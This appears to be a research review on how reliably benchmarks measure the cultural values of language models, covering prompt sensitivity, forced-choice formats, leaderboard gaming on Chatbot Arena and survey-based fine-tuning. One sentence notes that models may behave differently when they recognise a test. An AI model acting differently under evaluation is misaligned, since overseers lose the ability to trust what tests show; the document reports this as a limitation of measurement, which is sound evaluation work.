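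Khan and colleagues also tested for values that models might reveal without being asked directly. They took 100 cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and had GPT-4o rewrite each letter twice, once toward each end of the dimension, such as individualist and collectivist. The models judged the resulting 600 pairs. The researchers varied whether the models rated letters side by side or separately, whether they gave reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether they acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

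Asking the model to explain its rating had the largest effects, 0.77 for long-term versus short-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence versus restraint. Changing the role had effects of up to 0.37, while changing the number of points on the scale never had an effect above 0.09. Preferences on power distance, or acceptance of hierarchy, hardly changed under most of the variations. Some of the instability may be reasonable, since an applicant and a hiring manager can have good grounds for preferring different letters, and a model that has to explain its rating may judge more carefully. It's also unclear whether the task isolates values, because a letter rewritten in an "indulgent" tone may simply be a worse application.

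### Whether newer models are steadier

The models in that study are now old. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran a similar check on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, though most of the others were small open models. They used the ten questions behind the cultural map and 30 versions of the instructions, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

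$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 versions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and the abortion question had the highest typical ratio. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was above 1 on only one. But Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary Claude's random seed, so its true ratios may be higher.

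The 42% depends partly on how Nguyen and Ahmad add up the noise. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.6, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is 1.2. Adding the seed and prompt noise and dividing by $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ gives a ratio of 1.17, which fails. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers the ratio to 0.83, a pass. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the stricter version. The ratio also depends on the panel, because adding one unusual model raises $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ and makes every other model look steadier.

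More importantly, the ratio describes a single run of the questionnaire, and a benchmark can average many. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. The standard deviation was 1.23 on the ten-point scale. If the 30 prompts were a random sample of reasonable wordings, the standard error of their average would be only

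$$1.23/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.22.$$

Averaging across prompts cancels out random variation but not a consistent shift in one direction. Both the friendly and the combative tone tended to move models toward self-expression and secular values, so the average depends on how many prompts of each tone the designer includes. At most, a change of tone moved a model by 2.4 units on the map (Mistral-7B), about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral tone. A designer should set the mix of prompts in advance and publish the results for each tone as well as the average.

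Rewording a question to make it easier to administer can also hide a problem. Nguyen and Ahmad at first replaced "How important is God" with a question about "the role of God" because one model sometimes refused the original. The reworded question had the highest typical noise ratio in the set, 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the refusals returned. Refusals need their own category, because a model that refuses every time shows no variation and could look perfectly stable.

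### What a missing option did to the value of lives

Khan and colleagues used a prominent study to show how much a format can affect a conclusion. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B". From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their model, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

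$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average utilities of the two outcomes, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. They then calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

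The method Mazeika and colleagues use can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose a model saves a person from country X over a person from country Y 60% of the time, and both variances are 1. The formula gives a utility gap of about 0.36. They assume that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If it rises by 0.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm, then $e^{0.36/0.5}$, or about two, lives in Y have the same utility as one in X. A 60–40 split is therefore enough to produce a two-to-one rate, which a reader may mistake for a firm judgment that one life is worth twice another.

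Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had created the ranking. They had GPT-4o compare saving one person from each of two countries, for every pair of the same 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. They concluded that researchers had mistaken an effect of the question format for a deep bias in the model.

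In the original study, Mazeika and colleagues guarded against this by asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers. An indifferent model that always picks the option labelled A would then choose each country half the time, giving them equal utilities. So if one country still ranks above another, something other than a preference for the letter A must explain it. Mazeika also told another critic, in an online discussion of the paper, that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates. But repeating the test in the same format can't show whether a different format would give the same result.

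Both findings could be correct. GPT-4o may lean slightly toward some countries when it has to choose, and say that lives are equal when it can. The neutral answer is better evidence of what it would tell a user who asks about the value of lives, though it may only be a phrase learned in training. The forced choice is more relevant to a system that has to allocate a scarce resource, provided the lean also appears in such a task. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their experiment reproduces Mazeika and colleagues' general finding but not its exact numbers.

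*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a realistic task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made forced choices among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, for instance, and debt ranked last. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

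The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme settings. Two settings typically differed by a factor of about 1.55, which is still too much to treat a single exchange rate as a fixed property of a model. The models could explain their reasoning before choosing but couldn't declare a tie, so it is unclear whether a 2026 model would choose neutrality as consistently as GPT-4o did.

### Comparison with people

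A model's inconsistency is easier to interpret when compared with human variation. Khan and colleagues prompted their five models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each country. They divided the distance between the models' answers and people's answers by the distance between the answers of people in different countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a plain prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using half of the questions and human answers. Both ratios are above 1, so another country's population was a better guide to a country's views than the models were.

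Part of that gap probably comes from comparing individual answers with national averages. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question, a difference of 0.10. A model that must choose one of four options, scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, can get no closer than 0.12 to either average. This can't explain a ratio of 6.14, but it makes 1.94 less damning. Daryani and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability of each answer.

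Other evidence suggests that prompts can steer models only so far. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports on ten models that answered 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that country's, and worked better than switching to its language. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

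Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested the common assumption that models with better skills in a language also better reflect its speakers' values. They prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then correlated the share in favour with the share in real surveys. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the real surveys more closely in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched less closely. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to substitute a language test for a cultural one.

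A better predictor of cultural match was self-consistency, the correlation between a model's answers when asked about the same topics again. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because noise lowers any correlation. The standard formula is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{\text{model}}\,r_{\text{survey}}},$$

where $r_{\text{model}}$ and $r_{\text{survey}}$ are the self-consistency of the model and the survey. If these are 0.30 and 0.75, even a perfect match would show up as a correlation of only 0.47. A new version of a model could therefore climb a cultural alignment ranking just by becoming less erratic, with no change in the values it expresses on average.

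Rystrøm and colleagues found self-consistency between 0.66 and 0.84 in the human data, well above the models'. But they calculated the human figures by repeatedly resampling the survey's respondents and the models' by rewording the prompts, so the comparison favours people. It would be fairer to give people and models the same reworded questions. Khan and colleagues' figure of 0.114 has a similar limitation, since it measures how much countries differ, not how much people's answers change when someone reverses the options.

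### Whether the answers match anything else

Even a perfectly repeatable score needs evidence from outside the questionnaire that it is valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and their scores should separate that thing from others (discriminant validity). For example, two benchmarks of alignment with South Korea should rank models in a similar order. If either agrees just as well with a benchmark of alignment with Brazil, or with a mathematics test, it probably isn't measuring anything specifically Korean.

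Another check is to compare answers to statements with opposite meanings. A person who agrees with "I like to be the one in charge" will usually disagree with "I prefer to let others lead". Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and compared their scores on statements worded in opposite directions. Among people, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected. Among models, they were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Habits of answering accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation among models, compared with 9% to 16% among people. If all the statements in a questionnaire had been worded in one direction, a model's habit of agreeing would have produced a stable but misleading profile.

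The most useful outside evidence for a buyer is what the model does in a task. Didenko and colleagues summarise three studies, all with discouraging results. Shen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between the weight a model gave a value and its ratings of actions that express it. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task. In STONIC, a 2026 study of open models, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was practically zero (0.04).

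People don't always act on their stated values either, so it would be unreasonable to expect a correlation of 1. But correlations this weak don't help a buyer much. If a school wants to know how a tutor will respond to a student who asks about abortion, realistic student conversations will be better evidence than answers on a ten-point scale, though the conversations are harder to mark.

### Questions and settings outside the benchmark

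A score can be accurate for a benchmark's own questions and still be a poor guide to a model's answers on other topics. The models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. A benchmark with mostly tolerance questions would describe their answers on tolerance correctly but make them look progressive in general.

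Khan and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with Hofstede's questionnaire. They divided 65 countries among their five models, which answered as a typical person from each country. The researchers then grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, and again using every smaller set. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. With most of the dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Human data followed the same pattern, so the warning applies to cultural dimensions as much as to AI. Some of the rise is automatic, because a set of five dimensions already contains five of the six in the full set.

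Designers can run a more direct test by holding back whole topics, such as religion or work, ranking the models on the rest, and checking whether the ranking stays the same on the topics they held back. Holding back random questions is easier but gives a weaker test, because near-duplicates of those questions may remain among the ones used for the ranking.

Settings need testing too. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. On Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the prompt changed the results significantly in 10% of tests. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness, had a significant effect in 5%, about what chance alone would produce. Changing the writing task had one in 37%. A designer who checked only paraphrases and temperature would have called the ranking stable. Of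 the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant changes in 33 of 60 tests, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. The problem therefore doesn't seem to disappear as models become more capable.

Khan and colleagues write that stability, extrapolation and steering don't hold in general but may hold in particular cases. They caution against concluding from their work that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods before seeing results, and that others then try to overturn those results by changing the design.

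### A benchmark designed to be stable

GYROval, a more carefully designed benchmark from Didenko and colleagues, has 224 two-option questions, one for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight kinds of value. Depending on the role, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges another person's behaviour. Every role covers the same themes and kinds of value, so the researchers can see how changing the role affects the model's answers.

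GYROval tested 20 models, which on average chose the secular or "emancipative" option (favouring personal autonomy and equality) 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else. A score for one role can therefore be far off for another. GYROval also shows which models change most between roles. Mistral Medium 3.1 changed by less than 10 percentage points on either axis, while A-Vibe, a Russian model, changed by 50 points on the religious–secular axis.

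Didenko and colleagues argue that the models' ranking holds even though their scores shift. It does hold at the extremes, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. It is much less stable in the middle, where one model, T-Lite, ranged from 4th to 19th place. The average rank correlation between roles was 0.65 on the emancipative axis and 0.35 on the religious–secular axis; chance would give about zero. With so few questions per role, even perfectly stable models would reach only about 0.80 and 0.56. The religious–secular ranking is better than chance, but it would give a buyer very little help in choosing between two models in the middle. Language and temperature mattered less than role. Among 11 models that also took the test in Russian, the rank correlations between languages were 0.90 and 0.79 on the two axes.

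The design omits some basic checks. Didenko and colleagues used only one prompt template, so they don't know how rewording would affect the ranking. They also kept the two options in a fixed order. They could automatically identify which option counted toward the score in 141 questions, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that always picked the second option would score 91% on those questions, regardless of what the options said. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the surviving records don't show how many questions or which models it covered.

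They also examined the internal activity of a few smaller open models. They could predict a model's choice from this activity, and could often reverse the choice by altering it. They regard this as strong support for construct validity. The results show that the choices have a consistent internal cause, but that cause could be a habit of picking the second option. Because the options were in a fixed order, such a habit is hard to distinguish from a preference based on what the options say.

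No people have answered the GYROval questions, so a score of 80% can't show whether a model is more secular than the Dutch or less secular than Indonesians. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 20 models in the ranking, wrote the questions, and three experts screened them. Recruiting people in several countries would be expensive, but testing each question in both orders would only double the computation, and Didenko and colleagues plan to do this for some of the models.

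## How developers respond to a published score

The tests described so far measure a model as if it were fixed. Once a score is public and customers care about it, developers change the model, or how they report on it, to raise the score. Some of these changes are what the benchmark's designers hoped for, some are fraud, and many are ordinary commercial behaviour somewhere in between.

### From honest repair to cheating

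The most innocent response is to fix a fault that the score revealed. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) describes a project that trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on preferred answers to culturally sensitive questions. The share of its answers that the project counted as culturally harmful fell from 71.96% to 3.07%. The model may now treat its users that much better, which is the benchmark's purpose, but the same project created both the training examples and the test, so the model may only have learned to give answers that this test scores as safe. An outsider can check by writing new conversations on other topics and having people from the cultures concerned compare the old and new versions' answers. If the fault was really fixed, the new version should do better there too, though probably by a smaller margin.

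Developers can also train on material that resembles the test. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) generated training data about social and cultural norms, then tested the result on 44 World Values Survey questions about social values, norms and stereotypes, a category chosen because it matched the training data. This is a sensible way to test whether a method works at all, but a reader who sees only the score may assume that it also covers a culture's views on religion or the economy. Testing on those subjects would show how far the gain extends. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that such training can teach a model to use the language of humility or empathy without giving it a stable tendency to behave that way. For example, a model may learn to say "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

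Selective reporting is less innocent, because the developer knows about results that the reader doesn't. A developer might leave out a benchmark on which the model did badly, or choose the set-up that gives the highest score. Reiter (2025) recounts how Alejandro Cuadron reran a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. In Reiter's view, OpenAI had adjusted the benchmark in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Rerunning a test is the best check, and anyone with access to the model can do it. An easier check is to see which of the benchmarks reported for the developer's last model are missing this time.

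A developer that submits many variants of a model and publishes only the best score is harder to catch, because the other scores stay hidden. The leaderboard's operator can reveal them by publishing a log of every submission. Without a log, an outsider can retest the published variant on new questions and see whether its score falls.

Training on the test is cheating if a developer does it deliberately, but it can also happen by accident when test questions appear on web pages used for training. An outsider can check for either by seeing whether the score drops on reworded questions, or on new questions of similar difficulty written after the model's training ended. If a value benchmark is built on a survey, the published results serve as the answer key, so the best check would use survey questions whose results nobody has published.

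Sometimes the only safeguard against a developer training on a benchmark's problems is its promise not to. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, disclosed the arrangement until o3 came out, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but nobody could have told from the score whether it had.

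All of these checks have a further weakness, which is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can fail once people try to raise it. A small model shows how they differ. Let

$$S = Q + E,$$

where $S$ is the score, $Q$ is the quality people want, such as how well a model serves users from a given culture, and $E$ is the exploitable part, meaning anything else that raises the score. A lucky choice of questions belongs in $E$, and so does a confident tone that graders like.

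Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model. Their quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and their exploitable part, independently, with a standard deviation of 4. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If these quantities follow normal distributions, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points. Quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in the score, so it accounts for the same share of the gain:

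$$\Delta Q = 7.7 \times \tfrac{9}{25} \approx 2.8, \qquad \Delta E = 7.7 \times \tfrac{16}{25} \approx 4.9.$$

The top-scoring variant is 2.8 points better than the average variant, but its score makes the improvement look nearly three times as large. With 50 variants, the score rises by 11.2 points and the quality by 4.0. Choosing the top scorer can also reverse a ranking, because a rival whose models are 5 points better on average, but who submits only one, will usually lose to the best of the ten. Manheim and Garrabrant call this gap between score and quality the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it affects every imperfect measure.

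In the extremal form, a relationship that held among ordinary models breaks down at the extremes. More tactful models may generally give better advice, so a test that rewards tact works for a while. If a developer keeps optimizing for the test, the model ends up telling users whatever they want to hear. By then, $E$ is still rising, but $Q$ has begun to fall.

The causal form occurs when someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the quality it is meant to measure. Training a model on a survey's published tables might raise the score $E$ by 15 points without improving the quality $Q$, even if the two were closely correlated in earlier models. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a teacher who alters students' grades.

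In the adversarial form, someone has different aims from the people who set the measure. Suppose a developer wants sales, and sales depend on the score $S$. If a point of quality costs five times as much as a point of $E$, a budget that would buy 4 points of quality could instead raise the score by 20 points through $E$.

These forms overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart was writing about attempts at control, and picking the best of ten noisy scores isn't an attempt to control anything. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. A reader who knows how many variants a developer tried can discount the winner's score, but no such discount will help if the developer trained on the answers.

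### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best evidence of how companies respond to a prominent score comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above a rival should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points above should win about 52%.

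*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that a few large companies tested unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that only certain providers knew they could test privately.

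It is much less clear how far this raised anyone's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

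In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that this gap was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. But a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one, and so benefit from the noise. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had that margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high, which is enough to pass several rivals but well short of 100 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

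Arena also argued that the luck disappears as new users vote on the released model. This is true of noise, but a chatty or flattering style will keep its advantage because new voters will reward it too. If the leaderboard is only meant to show which answers people prefer, an agreeable style is part of the quality it measures rather than exploitation. The style becomes a problem when readers take the score as evidence of good advice. Arena had earlier replied that it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that this didn't address the main complaint, which was about companies picking that model from dozens.

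The other complaint was about who receives the data from each contest, which shows providers what real users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total for the paper's two open categories.

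To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Repeated questions may explain part of the gain, since 7.3% of the questions users asked in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

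Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and that the result is therefore not evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with the site's rankings. Arena's objection is reasonable, because a correlation found among models that nobody had trained for the test may not hold once models are trained for it, an example of Goodhart's law. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of gaming than they seem, because Arena questions come from real people, and a model that answers them better may be more useful even if it knows no more facts.

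The lead researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three such variants at a time. Arena instead said it would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The label addresses the effect of luck on the score, but readers still won't learn how many variants a company tested or how the others scored.

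### Llama 4, and the people who read leaderboards

Meta did its private testing just before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that one of the models, Maverick, quickly rose to second place on the Arena, which confused people who had tried it. The leaderboard version was experimental, tuned for conversation, and substantially different from the model the public could download.

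In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. A departing executive may hold a grudge, but LeCun's account fits what users had noticed nine months earlier when they ran the released model themselves. A customer who saw only the leaderboard would have had no reason to suspect anything.

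People can use a ranking they don't believe. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo, for *The Trust Paradox*. Seven knew that developers can tailor models to fixed benchmarks, and one brought up Llama 4. All eight expressed distrust of leaderboards, yet Sadeghi and colleagues report that they all still used them as "weak priors" to roughly narrow down which models to try. For the final choice, seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and seven tested models themselves. The three who worked on language processing had less freedom because reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with top-ranked models.

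Eight people from one network can't show how common this is. Five of them had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all eight used them. The remark about reviewers is probably the most telling, because it shows how a ranking can influence someone who doesn't trust it, much as the U.S. News rankings influenced deans.

All of this evidence concerns general preference rankings. Voters on the Arena choose the answer they like better, and nobody compares the winner with the values of a named population. A high Arena rank probably also brings a company more attention than a high score on any value benchmark, so companies are more tempted to chase it.

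### Training a model on survey answers

Research on value scores themselves has mostly studied the effects of training models on answers to the World Values Survey. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real respondents from twelve countries, including their age, religion and general outlook, and had the models predict each person's answers. Training used 15 questions and testing used six others. The table shows how often the predictions were right and how widely they varied within a country, with the variation among real respondents set at 1. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance from the human answers, where lower is better.

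| Model or rule | Correct answers (%) | Spread (people = 1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before any instruction training | 50.3 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B, built from it for use as an assistant | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B after training on survey answers | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Always giving each country's most common answer | 63.2 | 0 | – |

Survey training brought Tulu closer to people's answers, improving both accuracy and distance, but it also cut the spread to half of what it is among people. For Nigeria the spread fell to 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the rich Western democracies in the study. The rule in the last row, which ignores differences between people in the same country, beat all the models on accuracy, though Ziaei worked out the most common answers from the test data, which gave it some advantage. Making the model's output more random hardly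 changed the spread. When Ziaei trained a smaller model with a reward designed to match the whole distribution of answers, its spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose 60% of a country would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and nothing in the descriptions shows who would say which. A model that answers yes at random for 60% of the respondents will be right

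$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

of the time. A model that always answers yes will be right 60% of the time. A developer who trains for accuracy is therefore training the minority's answer out of the model.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found the same pattern in six small open models. They measured alignment as the similarity between a model's answers and those of the people it was imitating, and diversity as the difference between its answers when it imitated people from different countries. Training on survey answers raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, so a leaderboard that reported only alignment would have shown all six improving. But the models' diversity scores, which ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training, all fell below 11. Real people scored 37.9. On a question about attending religious services, the trained models mostly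 gave the answer that 39% of people had chosen, though one settled on an answer that only 6% had chosen.

Training can also move a problem to a different group. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes training aimed at the five groups that its models represented worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. In a Polish model, Bielik-11B, this reduced the measured bias by 16.8% and improved the representation of all five groups. But groups of elderly Chinese people then replaced groups of elderly Americans as the worst represented. An average would have hidden this change, so anyone checking such a repair should compare the worst-represented groups before and after training.

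Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, asked whether survey training helps with a practical task. They trained a separate version of each model for each of ten cultures, then had every version judge whether posts from each culture were offensive. If the training had captured something specific to Korea, the Korean version should have been the best judge of Korean posts. Their measure of distinctiveness is

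$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}},$$

where $M_{ji}$ is how well the version trained on culture $j$ judges posts from culture $i$. If the Korean version scores 30 on Korean posts and the best version scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average.

The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76, meaning versions trained on other cultures often did better than the matching one. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone can make different cultures' norms more alike. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, scored higher, at 0.92, but a high score doesn't prove the versions are distinct, since ten identical versions would score 1. Survey training also lowered Llama's average score on a test of factual knowledge from 45.4 to 42.8. When Adilazuarda and colleagues added short scenarios about everyday manners to the training data, Llama's distinctiveness score rose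 to 0.89 and its knowledge score to 50.4. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training on survey answers alone rather than from cultural training itself. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also treats this work as a sign that survey data alone may not be enough.

These experiments all used open models, most of them small, and a large company with better data might avoid some of the harm. They show what training on a survey does, but not whether any company has trained on one to raise its ranking.

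### When general ability passes for better values

A model's score on a values benchmark can rise simply because the model has become more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" for presenting a more capable model as a safer one. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore report steady progress on safety when it had only made its models more capable.

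Later work suggests a similar risk for value scores. Survey training made the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training better at judging offensive posts, but also reduced its share of unusable answers from 20.1% to 14.7%. Adilazuarda and colleagues think the model may just have become better at following instructions. In the instruction-trained version, unusable answers fell by half and the judgments got slightly worse. A model can also match a population more closely just by answering more consistently, as Rystrøm and colleagues' results showed. Benchmark publishers can check for these effects by reporting each model's general ability and rate of unusable answers beside its value score. If a general test predicts the ranking almost perfectly, the value score adds very little information.

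### Value capture

Developers who game a benchmark still know that its score differs from the quality it is meant to measure. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when people lose sight of that difference. Someone with rich and subtle values enters an institution that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and the simple version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone who took up running for their health may come to care only about their step count. They aren't cheating anyone, and they may be proud of their progress.

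A team building a tutor for Indonesian schools might begin by arguing about how it should talk to a religious teenager or correct a child without shaming them. Suppose the team then adopts a cultural alignment score. After a year of meetings about the score, "respecting Indonesian values" may mean only that the model's answers are close to the national survey results. The team no longer discusses manners because the survey doesn't cover them, though nobody decided they don't matter. This is harder to detect than gaming because nobody has a hidden intention. An outsider could ask the team to describe a conversation in which the model scores well and still treats the pupil badly. If nobody can think of one, the team has probably begun to treat the score as the value it was meant to measure.

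AI research looks vulnerable to this. Smart and colleagues found that most papers leave values undefined, and a benchmark can easily supply the missing definition. The Waterloo interviews are evidence against this, since most of those researchers trusted their own tests over any ranking. But they were choosing tools for their own work and could see when a model failed. A developer in California can't judge as easily whether a model has offended someone in Jakarta, and may have little besides the score to go on.

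### How far the comparison with universities holds

Several of the conditions that made law school rankings powerful also applied to Arena in 2025. One ranking dominated, tiny differences in score moved a model past several rivals, and outsiders acted on the result. A law school's rank also affects who applies next, and Arena has a similar feedback loop. To give users a better experience, it shows them its highest-rated models more often, and each appearance gives the provider another question to learn from. Nobody has measured how much this helps the provider's next model.

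Developers can change what a ranking measures more directly than law schools can. A law school that wants a higher median test score has to recruit students with higher scores and wait for the next entering class. This distorts how it awards scholarships, but the students it enrols do have those scores. A developer can train a model on the measure itself, and the Bielik experiment shows that this can take minutes. The model's answers to the survey can improve while everything else it says stays the same. A value score could therefore lose its meaning between one release and the next, whereas law schools took years to reorganise around U.S. News.

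Cheating on a model's score is easier to expose than cheating by a law school, because anyone can put new questions to a model as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun a school's year with different students. This check only works if the developer releases the version it submitted for testing, which Meta didn't do with Llama 4.

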